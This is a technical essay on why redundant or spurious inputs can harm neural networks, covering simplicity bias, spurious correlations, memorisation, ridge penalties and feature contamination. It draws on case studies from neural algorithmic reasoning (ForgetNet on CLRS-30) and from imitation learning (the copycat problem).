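*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) applied random rotations to real tables. Tree-based models were more accurate than neural networks before the rotations and less accurate afterward. Each column in such tables usually has its own meaning, such as age or weight, and the trees could use this structure until the rotations mixed the columns.

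The proof doesn't cover convolutional networks, because their small filters don't take a separate weighted sum of the whole image. A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one by setting some connections to zero and making others equal. But Li and colleagues construct a task with d inputs on which a convolutional network needs only a fixed number of examples, while a fully connected network under rotation-invariant training needs a number that grows at least in proportion to d². For fully connected networks trained with Adam, they prove a weaker result on another task, where the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to d. Convolution helps because it suits these tasks, which doesn't imply that a convolutional network will ignore an arbitrary extra input.

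The proof also does not cover attention, the weighting mechanism in transformers. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) shows that transformers have an advantage at picking out a few relevant items from a sequence. But if a fully connected layer reads several numbers at each position, the same step-by-step argument applies to rotations of those numbers. Attention may therefore make it easier to ignore whole positions without making it easier to ignore individual numbers within a position.

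Attention does not guarantee that a model will ignore useless inputs either. *TabPFN* (2022) reports that adding uninformative columns to its test tables lowered the accuracy of both TabPFN and plain networks, while the accuracy of a tree-based model stayed roughly constant. The paper suggests including more uninformative columns in the synthetic training tables. In the later tests by Hu and Ghelichi, TabPFN's accuracy stayed high, and its attention was concentrated on the two informative columns.

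A gate, a learned factor that scales a signal up or down, can preserve or break the symmetry, depending on its design. A network that computes the gate from weighted sums of all the inputs can still meet the conditions for rotation invariance. Giving each input its own learned factor breaks the symmetry, much as products do. A learned gate on a network's past states acts on values the network has computed itself. Those values need not have a symmetric distribution, so the theorems give no rate for this case.

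## Predictors that hold in training and fail in use

With enough data, the café owner's model would learn to ignore the dice, because chance correlations shrink as the records grow. More data doesn't help when an extra input really predicts the target while the owner is keeping records but stops predicting it afterwards.

Suppose the owner wants to know each morning whether the day will be busy or quiet, and both are equally common. The weather forecast is right 80% of the time. The owner also notes whether the office block's car park is full at eight o'clock, and this signal is right on 95% of the recorded days. The two signals are independent given the kind of day, so the car park signal is no more likely to be wrong when the forecast is wrong. Then the office block rents its car park to a hotel, and the car park signal is right only 50% of the time from that day on.

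The best classifier for the recorded days depends on which indicator to follow when the two conflict. When the car park is full but the forecast points to a quiet day, the relative probability of a busy day is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, and that of a quiet day is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. A busy day is therefore 83% likely (0.19/0.23). In the opposite conflict, a quiet day is 83% likely, so the best classifier always follows the car park.

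| Model | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy in use | Held-out log loss | Log loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Forecast and car park | 95% | 50% | 0.16 | 1.16 |

In use, the full model's log loss is higher than 0.69, the loss from giving both outcomes a probability of one half. When the indicators agree, the model still gives the outcome they predict a probability of 99%, though that prediction is now right only 80% of the time.

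All the harm here comes from the change in distribution. The car park adds real information in the recorded days, and estimation and optimisation error are both zero. Held-out data from the same period can't reveal the problem, so an owner who uses it to choose between the two models will pick the wrong one. Robot policies that learn to copy their own past actions can fail in a similar way. The full model would still be more accurate if the old relation survived on more than two-thirds of days.

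If the car park had matched on only 75% of the recorded days, the best classifier would have followed the forecast whenever the two disagreed, and its accuracy would have stayed at 80%. But networks don't always rely on the input that predicts best.

### Simple features

Researchers call gradient descent's tendency to find simple functions *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A numerical feature that separates two classes at a single threshold needs one piece, while one whose range is divided into seven bands, alternating between the classes, needs six.

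In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, each example had 50 numbers. One was simple but uninformative for 10% of examples, so it allowed at most 95% accuracy. The other 49 were banded, and each determined the label exactly. Small fully connected networks reached a test accuracy of about 95%. Shuffling the simple number across test examples cut this to 50%, while the networks were insensitive to the banded numbers. But when the researchers removed the simple number and trained again with the same number of examples, the networks reached 100%.

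This is the strong form of simplicity bias, in which a network uses only the simplest feature even though others predict better. Removing the simple input raised held-out accuracy by five points, so the paradox of the extra input can occur without any change in distribution. A capacity limit can't be the cause, because the same networks learned the banded numbers once the simple one was removed. Training accuracy was between 98% and 100%, so the networks had evidently memorised most of the examples that the simple number left undecided. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (an L2 penalty) didn't fix the problem.

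Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias relied on semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They rigorously define the bias for networks with one hidden layer and show that such networks have it.

Whether a spurious predictor does harm also depends on how hard the needed input is to classify compared with the spurious one. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) placed a spurious image above the needed one, which showed a coat or a dress. The spurious image matched the label perfectly in training. When it was a handwritten digit, which is easier to classify than the clothing, validation accuracy was 99.95% but fell to 51% once they blanked out the top half. When it was a photograph of a plane or a car, which is harder, accuracy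 was still 99% with the top half blanked out. Validation accuracy before blanking was nearly the same in both cases, so it didn't show which model relied on the spurious image.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found a less extreme pattern when they trained networks on logical functions of binary inputs. The needed feature always predicted the label correctly, and a simpler, spurious feature usually did. The networks eventually learned the needed feature, even when the two agreed 99% of the time, but took longer. A spurious feature nearly as complex as the needed one still slowed them down, so the division between harmless and harmful features is less clear than Murali and colleagues suggest.

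The delay occurs because, with log loss, each example pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer. Suppose the network has already learned a spurious feature that is right 95% of the time, and assigns 95% probability to the answer that feature predicts. Then 95% of examples push with a strength of 0.05 and the other 5% with a strength of 0.95, for an average of 0.095. Without the spurious feature, the average would start at 0.5, so learning of the needed feature begins with only 19% of the usual push. For a spurious feature that is right with probability q, Qiu and colleagues derive the ratio 4q(1 − q).

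Shah and colleagues used a fixed training set, whereas the conflicting study used a continuing supply of fresh examples. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, since a network can't memorise exceptions it sees only once.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a formula for how the amount of data matters. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. Using a feature costs L bits to describe the function that extracts it, plus e bits for each of N examples to correct that function's predictions:

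total cost = L + N × e.

A complex feature has a larger L than a simple one and, if it predicts better, a smaller e. Its total, L + Ne, is then lower when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in e.

This suggests why the network could learn the banded numbers alone but not alongside the simple number. Alone, a banded number saves one bit per example, because the two labels are otherwise equally likely. When the simple number is also present, the banded number saves a bit only on the 10% of examples that the simple number leaves undecided. If the simple number takes almost no bits to describe, the network needs about ten times as many examples before the banded number saves more bits than it takes to describe.

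The formula also implies that more training data can make a network perform worse in use. If the owner had photographs of the car park instead of a yes-or-no note, a network would need many examples to learn to read them. With few records it would rely on the forecast, and with more it would switch to the car park and later fail. Marty and colleagues produced both kinds of switch with handwritten digits. As data increased, the networks switched from colour, which was simple but unreliable, to the digit's shape. In a separate setup, they switched from the shape to a complex watermark that was more informative about the label in training. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory treats each model as using one kind of feature at a time, but the real networks shifted gradually and used mixtures near the switch.

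### Memorising the exceptions

Larger models can rely more on a spurious predictor because they can memorise the cases where it fails. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied this in two image datasets. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, the task is to tell blonde hair from other hair, and blonde men are rare. Sagawa and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by label and spurious attribute, and recorded the error in the group where the model did worst.

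They also *reweighted* the training examples so that each group counted equally. In the café example, this would give the days when the car park predicts wrongly the same total weight as the days when it predicts correctly. The car park would then be right half the time and the forecast 80% of the time, so a small model would rely on the forecast.

Reweighting worked for small models but failed for large ones. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Widening it lowered average error but raised worst-group error above 60%, even though the network fitted every training example. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit all the training examples did better than 42.4%.

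To explain this, Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with one needed feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. Each example's noise is nearly unique, so the classifier can memorise the example by putting weight on that noise, with almost no effect on other predictions. It can therefore fit every training example, and training finds the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Each memorised example adds to that sum, so training favours the feature that leaves the fewest examples to memorise.

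In 1,000 days of records, the car park is wrong on about 50 days and the forecast on about 200. A model with enough dice to memorise all these exceptions would tend to follow the car park, because it leaves fewer to memorise. Reweighting can't change this, because once a model fits every example, weighting them differently leads to the same final classifier. The dice do harm here by making it easier for the model to rely on the car park.

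Sagawa and colleagues prove that with enough noise features, the worst-group error is at least two-thirds, while a reweighted classifier without noise features can stay below a quarter. The proof requires the spurious feature to match the label in at least 99.95% of examples, but their simulations show the same effect at 90%. When they made the groups equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group. Replacing the spurious feature with noise also stopped larger models from doing worse on that group.

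Discarding data helps for the same reason. If the owner keeps all 50 misleading days and only 50 of the others, a model that follows the car park has 50 days to memorise, while one that follows the forecast has about 20. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups by keeping 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with reweighting, had about the same average error but a worst-group error of 25.6%.

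The effect of model size on worst-group performance depends on the training method. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of image and language models trained without reweighting. Larger models did no worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and on a language task. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that without reweighting the worst group fared badly at every size. A small model trained without reweighting already relies on the spurious feature, so added capacity does little further harm.

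### Penalties that spread the weight

A model can come to rely on a redundant input even if it has no exceptions to memorise. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse the case where the target depends only on the needed inputs, plus noise, but the extra inputs are correlated with them, as with temperature and the window count. To measure reliance on the extra inputs, they replace the needed inputs with those of an unrelated example and check how closely the prediction still follows the original target.

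Plain least squares with more examples than inputs gives the window count an average weight of zero. Noise moves the weight away from zero in any one fit, but it is as likely to be negative as positive. A ridge penalty can make the average weight positive. Suppose temperature and window count both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the true weights are 1 and 0. With unlimited data and a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights, the best weights are 0.725 and 0.225. Splitting the weight between the two inputs lowers the sum of squares, and the predictions stay almost the same as long as the inputs move together.

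On held-out days, these weights add 0.015 to the squared error. Once the offices have air conditioning and the window count varies independently of temperature, they add 0.126. A restricted model with the same penalty adds 0.008 in both cases.

A moderate weight penalty lowers held-out error when data is limited, though it would be unnecessary with unlimited data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough examples per input and uncorrelated needed inputs of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest held-out error lies in a range where reliance on unneeded inputs is positive and still increases with the penalty. Choosing the penalty by held-out error therefore produces a model with some of this reliance. A very large penalty reduces it, but only by shrinking all the weights.

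Their analysis counts an extra input as simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as with a background whose pixels change together. This differs from measuring simplicity by the number of straight pieces. In their bound, a model can rely more on an extra input when it is simple in this sense, and also when the needed inputs nearly determine it. They tested the first effect on photographs of boats and trucks, and found that spreading the background's variation more evenly across directions reduced the model's reliance on it.

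They also show how size can matter without any explicit penalty. When a network's first layer is random and fixed, and has far more units than there are examples, its predictions approach those of ridge regression on the original inputs, with a penalty that stays positive even if the experimenter sets none. This hidden penalty grows with the ratio of inputs to examples and with how nonlinear the hidden units are. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, a common type of unit produced a penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the extra inputs. Nearly linear units produced a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no such reliance. Without an explicit penalty, the formula does not depend on the network's width, which is at least consistent with Pham and colleagues' finding that still larger models did no further harm.

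Other work has found that L2 penalties reduce reliance on spurious features. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class. One to three images among 50,000 or more could be enough for a network to associate the pattern with the class. Accuracy hardly changed on ordinary test images but dropped when they added the pattern to them, and an L2 penalty reduced that drop. Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger L2 penalty lowered worst-group error in large reweighted models.

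The difference probably comes from the purpose of the extra weight. In those two studies, networks used large weights to fit a few unusual examples, which a penalty discourages. In the regression analysis, the extra input follows the needed one throughout the data, so sharing the weight between them lowers the penalty.

Khani and Liang (2020) prove in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious input can lower accuracy in linear regression with more weights than examples, even without noise. Removing it can also make the model more susceptible to other spurious inputs. Worse performance in use after an input is removed is therefore not proof that the input was a sound predictor.

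### Harm from inputs unrelated to the label

In the examples so far, the extra input did harm in use because it was correlated with the target in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that such correlations can't fully explain these failures, because a network can also learn inputs that are uncorrelated with the label. They call this *feature contamination*. Unlike fitting chance correlations, it persists even with plenty of fresh examples.

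The cause is the hidden unit. A ReLU unit, the standard type, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, and only examples with a positive sum change its weights. Take a needed input that is 1 on busy days and −1 on quiet days, and three irrelevant inputs that average 0.5 on both. Consider a unit whose output raises the predicted chance of a busy day:

1. Each busy day that activates the unit adds a multiple of that day's inputs to its weights, and each quiet day that activates it subtracts one. If both kinds of day activate it equally, the irrelevant inputs cancel out.
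2. As the unit learns the needed input, quiet days stop activating it. Busy days go on adding the irrelevant inputs, and nothing subtracts them any more.
3. The weights approach a ratio of 1 for the needed input to 0.5 for each irrelevant one. On a typical busy day the sum is 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75, and on a quiet day it is −0.25, so the unit still separates the two.
4. If the irrelevant inputs later average −0.5, the sum on a busy day falls to 0.25. The unit almost stops responding, although the needed input hasn't changed.

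Zhang and colleagues prove that networks with one hidden layer can fail this way. Error on the training distribution approaches zero while error after the shift stays high, even with weight decay. In a linear network, by contrast, the cancellation in step 1 never stops, so the irrelevant inputs gain almost no weight.

This seems to conflict with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks disregarded even useful features. But in the dataset they use for their theorem, the useless inputs average zero, so their sum over busy days alone is still roughly zero. Subtracting each input's mean before training might therefore prevent contamination by the inputs themselves. It wouldn't prevent contamination in deeper layers, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so have positive averages.

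The evidence from large networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal outputs of pretrained image models that cope well with shifted data. The copies performed about as well as the originals on the training distribution. On shifted versions of ImageNet, a large photo collection, they closed only about half the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations in the originals' outputs should have affected both originals and copies. This is a fair argument against blaming those correlations for the remaining gap, but it doesn't establish contamination as the cause, because the copies matched the originals only on training images, and many different functions could do that.

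They also added red borders, unrelated to the label, to small photographs. A deep network trained on these photographs learned features that were visibly different in colour, which is closer to a direct demonstration.

If an experimenter removes the extra input and retrains the model, accuracy in use should rise under either account. Held-out accuracy should fall if the input is like the car park, but stay about the same if the problem is contamination.

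## Networks that execute algorithms do better without their past states

An algorithm's instructions specify exactly what each step depends on, so we can be certain when an extra input is redundant, which is impossible with most real data. Bohde and colleagues therefore used algorithms for a retrained ablation. They trained networks to imitate 30 classical algorithms, with and without access to the networks' own past states, and tested them on larger problems than those in training. Removing the past states raised the score on 23 of the 30 algorithms.

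### The benchmark and the loop

The algorithms come from CLRS-30, a benchmark built from a standard textbook and introduced in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022). It represents every problem as a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. In a sorting problem, each number in the list is a node. Besides the problem and its answer, the benchmark supplies *hints*, which record the algorithm's state after every step.

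Insertion sort, for example, moves numbers one at a time from the unsorted part of a list to their place in the sorted part. Starting from 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, it reaches 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 after two steps. The hint records this order and marks where the sorted part ends. The next step puts the 3 between the 2 and the 4, whatever order the list started in.

A network imitates an algorithm by repeating three operations:

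1. An encoder turns the problem and the current hint into a list of numbers for each node.
2. A processor lets the nodes exchange messages and computes a new list of numbers for each node, called its *embedding*.
3. A decoder turns the embeddings into a prediction of the next hint or, at the last step, of the answer.

The predicted hint then goes back into the encoder. The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can run for more steps on larger problems.

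Most such networks also feed the previous step's embeddings into the processor. If x(t) is the encoded problem and hint at step t, and h(t) is the set of embeddings, the processor P computes

h(t) = P(x(t), h(t − 1)).

Veličković and colleagues included the past embeddings to give the model "long-range capacity". But they also designed the hints so that, as far as possible, one round of messages is enough to work out each hint from the one before. The past embeddings are therefore redundant whenever the current hint is correct. Bohde and colleagues removed them by changing the line above to

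h(t) = P(x(t)),

and called the resulting model ForgetNet.

The past embeddings are less certain to be redundant when the network has predicted the current hint wrongly. They may then contain information that the prediction has lost, which could help the network recover.

### What removal changed

Bohde and colleagues trained both models on problems with at most 16 nodes and tested them mostly on 64-node problems. They trained each model ten times per algorithm, using the same training settings throughout. The table gives average scores on the larger problems, where 100% means every prediction was correct. It includes G-ForgetNet, a version that can adjust how much it uses its past states.

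| Algorithm | With past states | ForgetNet | G-ForgetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 30.3% | 97.1% | 74.3% |
| Insertion sort | 70.6% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Bubble sort | 61.9% | 75.1% | 83.2% |
| Activity selector | 93.0% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 53.0% | 38.1% | 56.3% |
| Naive string matching | 80.3% | 62.2% | 97.0% |
| Average of all 30 | 73.2% | 79.0% | 82.9% |

The largest gain by far was on depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph as far as possible before backing up. That algorithm alone accounts for about two-fifths of ForgetNet's average gain. The median change across the 30 algorithms was an improvement of only about two points.

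The gain on depth-first search also depended on the training setup. When Bohde and colleagues trained one processor on all 30 algorithms together, removing past states still helped on 20 of them. But the score on depth-first search rose only from 36.4% to 38.5%, so past states can't be the only reason that networks fail at it.

### Why removal sometimes hurt

ForgetNet did much worse than the baseline on Floyd–Warshall, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes. Its training loss was also higher, so it did worse even on the problems it was trained on.

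Bohde and colleagues attribute this to how later steps train the processor. The baseline feeds the first step's embeddings straight back into the processor for the second step, while ForgetNet passes on only the predicted hint. Early in training that prediction is often wrong, so the processor has to learn the second step from bad input, and the errors accumulate over later steps. Removing the direct connection also makes it harder for training signals to travel back through many steps. Consistent with this explanation, the gap in training loss between the two models widened at later steps.

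The original benchmark avoided some of this trouble by feeding the network the true hint half the time during training. Bohde and colleagues always fed back the network's own predictions, which makes training more like actual use but exposes ForgetNet to its early mistakes.

### A gate that could have closed

G-ForgetNet is meant to keep the help that past states give early in training and drop them later. It multiplies each number in the past embeddings by a gate between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the current encoding and the past embeddings. Write g for the list of gates at a node. At each step, the training loss is then

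loss = hint loss + λ × (sum over nodes of the length of g),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty for open gates. Bohde and colleagues chose λ separately for each algorithm so that the penalty made up about half of the total loss after 6,000 of the 10,000 training steps.

They also tracked the *hidden-state norm*, the average size of the past embeddings that reached the processor. On Floyd–Warshall, it stayed large and fairly constant in the baseline but fell almost to zero in G-ForgetNet. By the end of training, G-ForgetNet was therefore using almost no input from the past, yet it scored 56.3%, compared with 38.1% for ForgetNet. Unless G-ForgetNet's processor amplifies the tiny values that remain, a network without past states can evidently represent a better function than the one ForgetNet learned. ForgetNet's poor result on this algorithm therefore looks like a failure of optimisation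 rather than a limit on capacity.

Bohde and colleagues interpret the baseline's large norm as a sign that the model fits noise from past states. But the norm measures only the size of the numbers entering the processor, not how much they affect the predictions or whether that effect is harmful.

G-ForgetNet beat the baseline on all 30 algorithms and beat ForgetNet on 26, but on depth-first search it scored 74.3% to ForgetNet's 97.1%. It could have matched ForgetNet as closely as needed by closing its gates, and the penalty encouraged closed gates. On this algorithm, the score rose with each tighter restriction on past states: 30.3% with free access, 48.0% with a gate but no penalty, 74.3% with both, and 97.1% with no access.

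The gate may have failed to solve the problem for several reasons. The gates can never reach exactly zero, and if they all close together, the penalty's effect on them weakens in proportion to their size. The processor also trains for thousands of steps while the gates are open, and may learn a solution that uses past states. The gates also depend on the network's current inputs, so gates that close on 16-node problems could reopen on 64-node ones. Bohde and colleagues measured the norms on 16-node problems, and the five algorithms they plot don't include depth-first search.

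### Is the harm overfitting?

The most direct evidence of overfitting comes from activity selector, an algorithm that picks as many non-overlapping activities as possible. The baseline reached a lower training loss than ForgetNet but scored worse on larger problems, 93.0% against 97.2%. A capacity limit or an optimisation failure would have raised the baseline's training loss, so neither explains this result.

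Bohde and colleagues report training losses for only one of the 23 improved algorithms, activity selector. They report no test scores on new 16-node problems for any algorithm, so their results can't separate ordinary held-out error from the effect of larger problems. Overfitting is therefore an inference for depth-first search and insertion sort, where the gains were largest.

Veličković and colleagues warned that a message-passing network with past states might overfit to details such as the size of the graph. Their results on new problems make this plausible. The network's score fell from 94.5% with 16 nodes to 5.3% with 64 on bubble sort, and from 100% to 72.7% on finding bridges, the links whose removal would split a graph. ForgetNet later improved on its own baseline in both tasks. If that baseline also did well on new 16-node problems, its failures come mainly from the change in problem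 size, and chance correlations matter less.

The change in size also affects inputs the network needs. CLRS-30 gives each node a position, evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and depth-first search uses these positions to choose which neighbour to visit first. With 64 nodes, the gaps between positions are a quarter as wide as with 16. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) trained a network without hints that executed depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs. When they gave it the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph, so that only the positions were unusual, its accuracy was no longer perfect. Unfamiliar positions could therefore explain part of the baseline's failure on depth-first search. But ForgetNet scored 97.1% under the same change in size, so the positions can't explain the difference between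 the two models unless past states made the baseline more sensitive to them.

There is some evidence of what a network does with its past states in insertion sort. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the benchmark's official baseline and applied its final decoder to the embeddings from every intermediate step. After four steps, the embeddings decoded to a fully sorted list for 32 of 64 test sequences, although insertion sort needed at least 14 steps for every test sequence. During training, the error on the final answer fell quickly, while the error on the hints barely improved.

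The network was apparently using its embeddings to prepare the answer early instead of following the algorithm. ForgetNet can't accumulate an answer this way, because it must pass everything through the predicted hints. This may explain its advantage on longer lists, but Mylonas and Spyropoulos ran these tests only on lists of 16 numbers, after just 1,000 training steps.

### When a perfect fit still fails

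The most detailed test of the overfitting explanation uses breadth-first search, which visits nodes in order of their distance from a starting node. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained 23 copies of a network with past states on 6,000 graphs of at most 16 nodes, then tested them on much deeper graphs in which every node had many neighbours. Six copies failed by marking nodes as reached before the search could have got to them. All six had reproduced every hint on every training graph, so the cause cannot be a capacity limit or an optimisation failure.

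The failure depended on past states. Erasing them every four steps at test time, while keeping the record of reached nodes, fixed five of the six copies. A network trained without past states, a design similar to ForgetNet, succeeded on these graphs in all 23 runs.

The training graphs allowed the error because they were shallow. In 99% of them, every node was within five steps of the start, so after step five the correct prediction was nearly always "reached". A network whose past states drifted towards that prediction over time would still fit every hint.

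The drift was set off by another input the network didn't need, each node's number of neighbours, which breadth-first search doesn't use. On the deep test graphs, every node had at least as many neighbours as the best-connected node in training. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained the network without this number, all 23 copies were perfect on every test graph, even though they still had past states. Adding 200 deep, densely connected graphs to the training set also worked.

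On shallower random graphs with 800 nodes, removing the neighbour count helped much more than removing past states. The original network got 58% of nodes right, the version without past states got 69%, and the version without the neighbour count got 100%. In this network, past states reduced accuracy mainly when combined with the neighbour count, which was also unneeded.

Removing the neighbour count doesn't always prevent failures on the deep graphs. Without it, 15 of 23 copies still failed when the network summed neighbours' states instead of averaging them. A sum grows with the number of neighbours, so it partly restores the missing input. Some of the benchmark's own networks, which never received the count, also marked nodes as reached too early, starting at step 18 or later.

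Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi kept the past states and changed only how the network learned to use them. They blocked training signals from passing backward between steps, so the error at one step couldn't adjust how earlier steps prepared the state. None of the 23 copies then failed in the original test. The difference from six failures is suggestive but not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.16). Blocking the signals didn't reliably help the version that used sums.

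### Other ways to restrict the state

Some newer designs keep a state but limit what it can contain. Yandex Research's *Neural algorithmic reasoning* notes that common architectures can represent the correct algorithm but still struggle on unfamiliar data. In the group's *Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning*, the states must come from a fixed, finite set, so they can't drift by small amounts. The resulting networks execute several algorithms perfectly, and the design makes it possible to prove them correct for any input.

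*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) compares two ways of maintaining a state on depth-first search. The networks train without hints, so they need some record of earlier steps. One network carries real numbers from step to step. At the depths it saw in training, it scores the correct answer about 15 points above the best wrong one. Deeper in the search, this margin falls to between −0.6 and 4.4, and the network answers wrongly when the margin is negative. The other network rebuilds its state at every step from the problem and a set of yes-or-no values, and it makes no errors on graphs of 64, 96 or 128 nodes.

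The second network also compares node positions directly instead of encoding them as numbers. When Mohsenvand restored the encoded positions, the margin stayed steady with depth, but accuracy fell on 128-node graphs. Rebuilding the state seems to prevent the drift, while comparing positions directly deals with the problem that Mahdavi and colleagues found. Even so, a network can carry its state and still score well. The network that carries real numbers averages 97.0% across CLRS-30, compared with 82.9% for G-ForgetNet.

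Restricting the state can make training harder, as it did for ForgetNet on Floyd–Warshall. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built an insertion-sort network with six possible states per node. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers correctly. But training required an extra signal indicating when each number had reached its place. Without it, the same architecture sorted no lists correctly, even at the training length.

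## Robot policies that see more history

Robots often learn by *imitation*. An expert, usually a person controlling the robot remotely, performs a task many times while the robot records its observations and the expert's actions. A network called the *policy* learns to predict the expert's action from the observations, then controls the robot by itself. The simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, is ordinary supervised learning.

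Past observations can help because a single camera image doesn't show, for example, how fast the car ahead is moving or how many spoons of sugar are already in the cup. But if the current observation contains everything the expert responds to, past observations are redundant.

In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested driving policies with and without the car's current speed as an input in CARLA, a photorealistic driving simulator. With the speed, policies that saw only the current observation completed 42.7% of test drives in dense traffic, while those that also saw the six previous observations completed 33.0%. Without the speed, the figures were 9.2% and 25.7%. The past observations evidently supplied the missing speed, but lowered the completion rate when the policy already had it. The harm is less certain than the benefit, because the success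 rates of the policies without history had a standard deviation of almost nine points.

### Copying the previous action

Suppose an expert driver brakes at a red light for 60 steps, then accelerates for 40 more after it turns green. A policy that always repeats the expert's previous action makes one mistake in these 100 steps. A policy that looks at the light but misreads 3% of the images makes about three. Behavioural cloning therefore favours copying, and so does a test on new recordings of the expert.

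When the policy drives, the previous action it receives as input is its own instead of the expert's. It brakes because it was braking a moment ago, so the car never moves. The expert's last action was informative because the expert was watching the road, but the policy's last action reflects only information the policy had already used.

The red-light example comes from *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* by Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), who call this failure the *copycat problem*. They point out that a policy can copy past actions without receiving them as input, because it can often infer them from two successive observations.

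The copycat problem is a special case of *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) had described causal confusion a year earlier, using the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. Masking the dashboard means the policy has to learn when to brake from the road.

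De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's inputs. In the control tasks, the comparison policies received random noise in its place, so both kinds of policy had the same number of inputs, and they used the same networks and demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the comparison policies approached the expert's reward. The policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had lower held-out loss than the comparison policy but earned less reward.

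The same pattern appears in a driving experiment by Wang and others (not the video researchers), whose results de Haan and colleagues reproduce. Policies that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than policies that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But when driving, they averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38 and needed more than twice as many interventions.

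Wen and colleagues cite several such reports, in which history improved the likelihood of held-out demonstrations while reward fell, and conclude that "there is no overfitting". Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, also say the copycat problem is not overfitting, because training and validation loss are both low. This is correct if overfitting means learning patterns that hold only in the training examples, because the link between successive expert actions holds in every new demonstration and breaks only in rollouts.

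The 2020 paper's experiments show a milder form of the problem. Wen and colleagues hid the velocities in six simulated robot tasks, so a second observation supplied information that the policy needed. Adding history raised the average reward in five of the six tasks, but the policies still scored much lower than the experts. This left open whether copying accounted for part of the remaining gap.

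### Measuring how much a policy copies

To detect copying, Wen and colleagues measured *action predictability*. They recorded a policy's rollouts and trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, without observations. They did the same with the expert's recordings. If a policy's actions are easier to predict than the expert's, the policy is probably copying its earlier actions.

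The policies' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. For Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the policy. Some policies for a running robot never moved it from its starting position. Across the tasks, the more predictable a policy's actions were relative to the expert's, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it tended to earn. Six tasks of differing difficulty are weak evidence for a correlation, but the researchers also intervened directly on the copying.

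They split the policy into an encoder, which turns observations into features, and a second part, which turns features into actions. They trained a separate network, the adversary, to predict the previous action from the features, and trained the encoder to make that prediction fail. Removing everything about the previous action would have discarded useful information, since successive actions are often similar. They therefore also gave the adversary the current action, so that the encoder would remove only the information about the previous action that the current action didn't already provide.

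On Hopper, the adversary raised the policy's error on held-out expert actions about tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but the reward rose from 293 to 683. The reward reached 1,086 when the researchers also limited how much information the features could carry. Most of the lost accuracy had evidently come from a cue that was useless or harmful in rollouts.

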